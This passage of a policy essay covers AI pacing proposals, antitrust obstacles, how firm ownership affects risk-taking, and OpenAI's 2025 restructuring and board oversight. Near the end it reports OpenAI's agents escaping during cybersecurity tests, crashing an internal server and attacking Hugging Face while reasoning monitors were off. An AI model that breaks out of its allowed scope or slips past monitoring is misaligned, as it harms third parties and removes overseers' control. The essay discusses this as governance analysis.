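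The companies' main answer is embedded evaluators, who have already produced a useful finding. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A company protecting its image would be unlikely to volunteer that it had sped up during a year of calls to slow down.

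However, the evaluators have not received quite what Amodei promised. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits with results that can't be compared.

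Pachocki's perplexity limit would give everyone the same number to check. OpenAI published its own figures even though they help competitors see where it stands. But companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining, which account for most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing.

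### Who could stop a company?

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and find that nothing connects the three. Companies build and decide, while evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop", even when they find a company breaking its word. Governments can regulate only within their borders.

OpenAI's accident shows why the authority to stop must come with the ability to check. Its engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person behind each important decision, a written record of who objected beforehand, and protection for anyone who says no. Their model is the cord that any Toyota assembly-line worker can pull to halt the whole factory without being punished.

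They ask companies to begin by publishing who holds the power to stop a training run or a release, and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. One company could do this next week without waiting for its rivals, because it would not have to slow down or reveal anything about its models. This is a weak step, since it does not make anyone use the power. The next step would be a contract giving an outsider the power to stop a company, followed eventually by a law. Anthropic's training delay meets part of the test, because Amodei has given dates and put his name to it. But Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

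The groups Ostrom studied usually began by punishing rule-breakers with small fines. AI companies have no such fines, and if a rival breaks a promise to slow down, the obvious response is to speed up too, which puts everyone else at greater risk. Amodei relies on a milder form of pressure that he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz agrees that the effect is real but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to please their new employer. The pressure works best on practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, so it is poorly suited to preventing secret training runs.

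The accord also lacks a way to settle disputes. Farmers around Valencia in Spain take quarrels over irrigation water to a court of elected farmers that meets every Thursday. Rival developers would need to decide whether a new model really advances the frontier, or whether an experiment is safety research. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, but nobody has the job of ruling on such questions.

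### Antitrust law

Ostrom's seventh feature is a government that lets users organise. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and anyone injured by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. Courts are especially hard on agreements to sell less. In the two-lab example where each Fast lab earns 40 of new money, two labs that agreed to be Careful would give up 80 between them, and some customers would go without a product they wanted. The agreement would also spare strangers 100 of harm, but a court might refuse to count that. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that Congress should weigh such dangers against competition.

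*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could work together, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power, and pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for its members to share information. A joint pause carries far more legal risk than a shared test because it restricts output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating.

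On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers may find their claim hard to prove, because American courts require evidence of an agreement, and executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily made one. But the suit gives every company a reason to act alone, because delaying its own model involves no agreement with rivals, even though restraint by a single company achieves the least.

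In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have some reason for caution, because an exemption broad enough to cover limits on training could also hide an agreement on prices. Felstead proposes both guidance and new legislation modelled on existing laws for shared research and information. Under one of those laws, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture risk only ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Guidance is quicker, but it only describes what regulators will tolerate. It does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the September lawsuit. Companies that want to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI therefore probably need Congress to pass a law.

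### The charge of regulatory capture

When companies ask for a law, critics suspect them of writing it for their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that established developers would "close the club" by writing rules that only they could afford to follow. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei said a lot about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

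Amodei gave the critics some support in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. But a company trying to capture its regulator would want a federal law that blocks stricter state rules and protects it from lawsuits, and the November plan offers neither. Amodei says states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that companies that obey the federal law should still be open to lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the plan, strongly agrees with him on both points.

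The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost about the same for companies of any size, so they burden newcomers more, though a company that can pay for frontier training can probably afford them. The waiting period, at least as Anthropic applies it to itself, covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that was catching up could use its newest model for research immediately while the leader had to wait.

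## Do firms with other kinds of owners take fewer risks?

An agreement among rivals leaves each company with the same owners, who still gain when it moves faster. Another way to change a developer's incentives is to change its owners. In most large companies, investors elect the directors and receive the profits, but foundations, customers, workers and governments own companies too. Economists have compared many of these with investor-owned firms in the same industry, and in a few industries they have counted failures and deaths.

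### Who controls and who profits

| Kind of company | Who holds control | Who receives the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | Shareholders, who elect the directors | Shareholders |
| Foundation-owned | A foundation bound by its charter | The foundation, for reinvestment or good causes, and any outside shareholders |
| Customer-owned mutual | Formally the customers, in practice often the managers | The customers, mostly through reserves that stay in the business |
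| Worker cooperative | The workers, usually with one vote each | The workers |
| German company with worker board seats | Shareholders and employees, with up to half the seats each | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit | A board, which often chooses its own successors | Nobody, since any surplus must serve the purpose |
| State firm | Ministers or officials | The treasury |

In the largest German companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

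Foundations separate control from profit in several ways. At the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, a foundation holds about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes, so outsiders can buy the rights to most of the profits without gaining control. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation holds more than 90% of the capital but no votes, and a small group of trustees with hardly any capital holds nearly all the votes. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns the optics company Carl Zeiss outright. Lawyers and campaigners call such arrangements steward ownership, because control lies with people who are bound to a purpose and cannot sell that control to the highest bidder. This blocks the kind of takeover that leads to what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

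Denmark is the best place to study foundations as owners. Foundation-owned companies make up about a tenth of Danish private business and carry out half of the country's research, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of these companies with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012.

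The foundation-owned companies borrowed less. Shareholders' own money paid for 52% of their assets on average, against 42% at the other companies, and the gap was still 6 percentage points when Thomsen and colleagues compared them only with family firms. Managers also stayed longer at the foundation-owned companies, although after a loss-making year they left sooner than managers of family firms did.

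Foundation-owned companies also lasted longer, with a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. But founders typically hand over their companies after about 30 years, so a business that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Among companies that reached age 30, about 80% of the ordinary firms were gone by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. Even this comparison overstates the foundations' advantage, because Thomsen and colleagues counted a firm that merged into another as gone, and foundations seldom sell. Cautious founders may also be more likely to choose foundations.

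On a broader index of long-term behaviour, which covers investment, employment and financing, foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 and other companies scored 0.46. The difference came mainly from financing. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment than the others. The Danish evidence therefore shows that foundation owners are careful with debt, but it gives little sign that they invest more for the future.

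That caution may reduce returns. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany earned slightly lower returns than similar family firms. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* found that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings, but such ratings depend heavily on companies' own disclosures. None of this research measures accidents or injuries.

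### Savings banks with and without shareholders

American thrifts, the savings banks and associations that lend mainly for housing, allow a clearer test of whether ownership affects risk-taking. Some have shareholders and others are mutuals that formally belong to their depositors, but both kinds follow the same regulations.

*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) covers 1,160 smaller thrifts that were open at the end of 2006. By the end of 2013, 11.5% of the thrifts with shareholders had failed, compared with 2.3% of the mutual thrifts. Part of the gap reflected other differences, such as how much capital each thrift had and how far local house prices fell. After allowing for these, the paper estimates that a thrift with average characteristics had about a 2.5% chance of failing, rising to 4.4% if it had shareholders.

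The only kind of lending that predicted failure was lending to developers for land and construction. Stock-owned thrifts did far more of it than mutuals. Among thrifts under the main federal supervisor, 55 stock-owned ones but only three mutuals had put more than a fifth of their assets into such loans. Sixteen of those 55 stock-owned thrifts failed.

An example with invented numbers shows why shareholders might want the risk. A thrift with $5 million of its own capital can make loans that are equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $30 million. The loans lose $5 million on average, but the shareholders gain $7.5 million on average because they can lose only the $5 million they put in. If the thrift fails, the government's deposit insurance pays the other $25 million, for an average cost of $12.5 million. The thrift's shareholders, like the two AI labs that go Fast, profit from a danger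 that falls mostly on others.

The manager of a mutual, by contrast, owns no shares, so they receive little of the $20 million, and they lose their job if the thrift fails. They therefore turn the gamble down even if they don't care about the taxpayer. They are also hard to remove, because depositors rarely vote or sign their votes over to management. Economists have long suspected that mutual managers overpay themselves and run their thrifts inefficiently, but the same comfortable position also makes them careful, because they want to keep it.

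Thrifts that changed their form of ownership are especially informative. *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutuals between 1982 and 1988, and that thrifts bought riskier assets after converting from mutual to stock ownership. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) follows two thrifts that were much alike before 1983. One converted and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it failed. Conversion may not cause the extra risk-taking, since a thrift that already planned to gamble might convert in order to do it. But the shareholders' gain in the case study is what the invented gamble would lead us to expect.

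### Nursing homes and nuclear plants

In American nursing homes, the risk falls on patients. Private equity firms, which buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, acquired 1,674 homes between 2000 and 2017. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to study what happened after these acquisitions.

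In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, deaths during the stay or within 90 days of it rose by about 2%. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients and homes. People tend to choose the nearest home, so where they live partly decides whether they end up in one owned by private equity, whatever their health. Measured this way, deaths rose by 11%, or roughly one or two more for every hundred patients.

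Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The government provides about three quarters of an average home's revenue, and patients are often too ill or confused to judge the care they get. All the homes in the comparison were for-profit, so the study shows the effect of a stronger and more urgent profit motive, not the effect of running homes for profit.

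Nonprofit homes also tend to do better than for-profit ones. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, an Australian study, found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in cities and a 17% higher risk in nearby regional areas, after adjustment for age, sex and illness. But rates of emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays were no different, and people who choose different kinds of home may differ in unrecorded ways.

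The harm private equity does varies by setting. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* reports that after private equity firms bought American primary-care practices, patients made about 1.4% fewer emergency visits, and avoidable hospital admissions did not change significantly.

The nuclear industry offers the clearest evidence on the other side. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the buyers sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the sold reactors with the unsold ones, before and after the sales. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious penalties and workers' radiation exposure all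 fell at the sold plants, even though those plants were producing more electricity.

The likely reason is that a reactor costs little to run once it is built, so each day offline loses a lot of money. A company selling at market prices had a strong reason to avoid faults that cause shutdowns, whereas a utility could often pass its costs on to customers.

The improvement itself is doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of such studies. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and it disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Still, neither analysis found that the sales made the plants more dangerous, though critics had predicted they would.

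### Why the results differ

| | Can customers judge the danger? | Can a regulator stop the operator? | Does the danger cost the owner money? | What a stronger profit motive did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts | Insured depositors have little reason to try | In the 1980s regulators often let insolvent thrifts stay open | Only up to the owner's capital | Raised risk |
| Nursing homes | Rarely | Officials publish ratings, which hardly change patients' choices | Little, because public money keeps coming | Raised deaths |
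| Nuclear plants | No | Yes | Yes, through lost sales | No clear harm |

Owners can have a financial reason to run plants safely even when their customers know nothing about safety. Electricity from a badly run reactor is as useful as any other, and its buyers don't know the condition of the pumps. But the regulator inspects plants and can shut them, so a danger hidden from customers can still cost the owner money. Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator and might not last if the rules became looser, or at a plant facing closure, whose owner would have little future profit to protect. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of nuclear power and finance, noted that American nuclear plants appeared to have the better recent safety record.

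Ownership therefore seems to matter most where nobody else penalizes firms for taking risks. Frontier AI developers are mostly in that position. A customer notices if a model deletes files, but not if it helps a stranger build a weapon. Outside evaluators can warn a developer but cannot stop it. On this evidence, a change of owner should reduce risk-taking more in AI than in a nuclear industry that already has a strict regulator.

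How much less risk a firm takes under a different kind of owner depends on what the previous owner wanted. Managers of mutuals are careful because they do not share in the gains from risky bets. AI developers also compete for prestige, for influence over the technology and, in some cases, to keep it from less responsible people. Those motives would remain under a new owner who takes no profit.

### Not-for-profit labs

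In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies competing for profit and growth will build AI that serves those ends. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of economic growth. They propose that governments and companies convert the core AI labs into not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership, and they expect this to make the race between companies less intense.

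The thrifts give this some support, since an owner who cannot keep the profits has less reason to put other people's safety at risk. But O'Neill and colleagues propose ownership that is both democratic and not-for-profit, and these two features can conflict. A worker cooperative is democratic, yet its members share the profits. If the staff of a leading AI lab owned all of it, each of them would gain far more from a fast release than they do now from their shares. Only the not-for-profit part of the proposal removes that incentive. O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong case for national or international development, because everyone has a stake in AI, not only the employees of a few companies.

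The proposal's effect also depends on how many labs convert. A single not-for-profit among profit-seeking rivals would, like the lone Careful lab, give up income to a competitor. And somebody would have to compensate the existing investors. Buying Anthropic at the value it reached on its first day of trading would cost about $2 trillion.

### Seats on the board

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of recommendations to AI companies, proposes smaller changes. It recommends giving committees of workers a say in decisions that management now makes alone, and creating a council of experts and ordinary citizens that might hold a seat on the board. To lock in a company's purpose, it suggests that a perpetual purpose trust could own the company, or that an outside body could hold a "golden share", which carries the right to block specific violations of the mission.

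Supporters of worker board seats point to Germany, where they say the seats encourage companies to invest in capital assets instead of paying out to shareholders. That is good in most industries, but in AI the capital assets are chips and data centres, and the problem is haste, not a reluctance to invest. Draheim and Franke found that German worker seats had effects similar to foundation ownership except on financing, where foundations were more cautious about debt.

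German worker directors also represent people whose main stake in the company is their job, whereas staff at frontier developers often hold shares too. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to gain a fortune. Worker directors could still help bring bad news to the board, since engineers know about flaws that other directors never see. They would be more credible on safety if they were elected from staff without large shareholdings.

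Giving the public seats on the board did not stop many of Spain's savings banks from taking large risks. *Does Ownership Affect Bank Profitability* describes some European savings banks as foundations in which depositors, employees and local governments all have a part. Spain's savings banks had boards drawn from these groups, and before 2008 many of them lent heavily to property developers. The state had to rescue several, including Bankia, a merger of seven, in 2012. Local politicians had reasons to like the building boom, which brought jobs and tax revenue to their towns. A seat on the board protects outsiders only if the person who holds it would be harmed by the risks the firm takes. A government's representative on an AI company's board might well want the company to go faster.

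The golden share avoids some of these problems because its holder receives no profit and needs only a veto. It also doesn't require anyone to buy out the investors. But the holder must know when to use the veto, so the share would have to come with access to the company's internal test results.

### What does not carry over to AI

Foundations work best as owners of companies that can fund their own growth. Thomsen and colleagues warn that a foundation-owned company needs enough cash flow to finance much of its expansion, and the Collective Intelligence Project makes the same point about purpose trusts. A company that earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests all its earnings takes about seven years to double in size. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter of 2026, and the company still went to the stock market for more money.

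Mutual thrifts faced a smaller version of this problem. For a long time they could grow only by retaining earnings, until a 1987 law let them sell minority stakes to investors through a holding company. A foundation has kept control of Novo Nordisk, a very large listed company, but Novo Nordisk can pay for new drugs with sales of old ones. Investors without votes have little influence over a company that already has their money, but considerable influence over one that needs more from them next year. A frontier AI developer that had to keep raising money would therefore still have to please them, even if a foundation or similar owner controlled it.

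AI markets also move faster than the thrift industry did. A thrift that refused risky building loans in 2005 could still be in business when its bolder competitors failed a few years later, so its managers could benefit from their caution during their careers. AI customers can move to a better model in weeks, so a careful developer may lose its place in the market long before its reckless rivals suffer the consequences. An accident at a rival might also hurt the careful developer as badly as the others.

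The worst case for AI is also far larger than anything in these studies. Economists can compare owners because thrifts fail and patients die often enough to count. Hausman acknowledges that the most important nuclear risk, a catastrophe, does not show up in the data, and assumes that plants with fewer small faults are also less likely to have one. That assumption may not hold for AI, because a model could behave well in everyday use and still cause a disaster when a situation allowed it.

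An owner's wish to preserve a company does not protect the public from a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage. Its owner can lose only the $100 billion, so a foundation devoted to preserving the company has no more reason than an ordinary shareholder to worry about the other $900 billion. The foundation would need a charter that required it to consider harm to outsiders, like the one OpenAI adopted when it was a nonprofit, and the trustees would have to follow that charter when the company next needed money.

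## What became of OpenAI's limits on profit?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that meant to publish its findings free of royalties. In its first tax return, it described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It has since changed its structure twice, in 2019 and 2025, both times to raise money.

### A cap of 100 times

A nonprofit has no shares to sell to investors or give to staff. This made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay its researchers, as Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, wrote in The Conversation that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024.

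Investors in the subsidiary had limited control over it and a limited claim on its profit. The nonprofit's board ran the business, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

A cap that high makes no difference to an investor who hopes to make ten times their money, but it matters for enormous wins. Suppose an investor sees a 1% chance that a stake will return 1,000 times its cost, and otherwise expects nothing. Without a cap, the stake is worth ten times its cost on average. With the cap, it is worth exactly its cost, so the investor has no reason to buy it. The cap therefore left ordinary commercial incentives alone but weakened the incentive to bet on winning a race for the whole market.

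### The board removes Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he had his job back. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety.

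The episode was therefore not a contest between safety and profit, but it showed that the board could not carry out a decision that staff and investors both opposed. The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, and no investor had a vote. But the board would have had little left to control if the researchers had left, and many of them held stakes whose value would grow with the company.

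### Money that could turn into debt

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company, whose investors could own shares with no limit on their returns.

Microsoft, the largest investor, had not come near the cap. When OpenAI converted a year later, Microsoft's $13.8 billion investment had become a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had put in. Investors evidently valued the chance of far larger gains, which the cap took away.

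In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded health care, education and science. Public-interest lawyers and a former OpenAI employee campaigned against the plan. Their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

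The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities. Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Both pressed for changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still intended to remove its profit cap. That month OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it was complying fully with the law and that many of its opponents' legal arguments would fail "under a fair account of the facts".

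The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, more than six times the sum that had prompted the restructuring.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

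Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The law does not specify how much weight each deserves. A board that considers the danger of a new model and decides that the revenue matters more has probably done its duty, provided that the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that no sensible person would approve.

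Only shareholders can sue a PBC for failing to strike this balance, and they are the people who gain most when it favours profit. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI has recently sought from investors, 2% would cost $25 billion. Someone injured by a model can still sue for the injury, as they could sue any company, but not on the ground that the directors gave too little thought to people like them.

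Delaware also requires little disclosure from a PBC, only a statement to shareholders every two years. Not For Private Gain notes that Delaware does not require a yearly public report. Ebrahim writes that PBCs must issue one, but that is true only in some states.

Companies can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status in 2024, the same year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Because a company can drop the status so easily, adopting it gives rivals little reason to expect restraint.

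### What the attorneys general obtained

PBC law alone would have put little in place of the cap. The stronger protections come from conditions that OpenAI accepted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a nearly identical agreement with Delaware:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Both powers last for as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
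- On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the Foundation's board.
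- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The rule on safety goes much further than PBC law. In the example of the two AI labs, the rule would require directors to ignore the 30 of profit that a lab gains by going Fast and consider only the harm. Its reach depends on which decisions count as "safety and security", and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets those words.

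The Foundation also received about 26% of the PBC's shares, then worth some $130 billion. The size of this stake does not determine who chooses the directors, although Ebrahim concludes that the Foundation gave up nearly three quarters of its control. The other shareholders have one way to push back, which is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted all its shares against a removal, holders of about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it.

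| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing | Appointment of directors, and safety decisions |
| What does the nonprofit earn? | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Perhaps 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
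| Can attorneys general step in? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly | Yes, through the nonprofit and the written terms |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most valuable work better than people.)

The result is clearly stronger than the first plan, under which only shareholders could have objected if the PBC ignored its mission. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, also told Stokel-Walker that it improves on the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. In one respect, the attorneys general may even have stronger oversight than they did under the old structure. They could always investigate the nonprofit, but they now also have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with its directors and the PBC's executives.

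The PBC also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, the Charter commits the PBC to stop competing with that project and start helping it. No other term deals so directly with the race between developers. But OpenAI left this commitment out of the PBC's certificate, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding.

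The effect of removing the profit caps is harder to judge because OpenAI has never disclosed them in full. Suppose they would have let investors collect $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion in profits, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit's share would have been $9 trillion under the old terms and would be $2.6 trillion under the new ones. In this example, the public does better under the new terms until profits reach about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. The caps were meant for a world in which one company earned a large part of everyone's income, which is where removing them costs the public most.

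The figures leave out the Foundation's right to more shares, which it receives only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed what this right is worth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the right gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and might influence the committee that decides whether to halt a release.

### A shorter mission statement

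In November 2025, soon after the conversion, OpenAI released its tax return for 2024. In its 2023 return, it had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the new return, it described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, who first noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI now put profit ahead of safety. He argued that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when their mission did not mention it.

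Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the tax returns and found that OpenAI added the word "safely" only in 2022, although every version since 2016 had mentioned "safe" AI. This contradicts Gioino (2026), who wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return. The phrase about financial return had also been in the mission statement from the start, so removing it was as sharp a break as removing the mention of safety.

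OpenAI explained the new wording of its mission when it announced the restructuring, before Ebrahim's article. In the passage Gioino quotes, the company says it rephrased the mission and planned to pursue it mainly "by attempting to build safe AGI". It says the new words serve "the same goal". Its website still lists safety as one of the mission's requirements.

OpenAI's defense of the wording is reasonable. Its Charter had used nearly the same words for the mission since 2018, and the memorandum requires directors to put that mission first on safety. The deletion therefore matters less than the memorandum, which the attorneys general can enforce. OpenAI's explanation does not cover the phrase about financial return, but a company with shareholders could hardly have kept it.

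### Has the Foundation used its powers?

When the conversion went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review of OpenAI's compliance, counts this in the company's favour but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The delays could have lasted days or months. No public account describes the committee blocking a release outright.

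The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed such tests on 7 July, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. During those tests, it had not been running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

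The committee oversees development as well as release, so overseeing these decisions was part of its job. But OpenAI has not said whether anyone told it about the early warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

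Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, and Altman or someone he designates decides. The committee can overrule that decision, but it can act only on the information it has.

The Foundation's board is also nearly the same as the PBC board it oversees. Nine of its eleven directors sit on both, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published on the agreement's first anniversary. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who served only there. He can attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot vote. If the Foundation ever needed to replace the PBC's directors, the nine shared directors would be voting on their own removal.

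Several of the nine also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, bankers who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers, and Taylor's company, Sierra, is a partner. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano was appointed for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but Not For Private Gain had asked for an independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description better than another banker would.

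The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams, including the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told TNW, for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that the Preparedness team still existed after a reorganisation, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself.

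### Three researchers dismissed

A committee without its own staff has to rely on employees to tell it what is going wrong. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, gives the fullest account.

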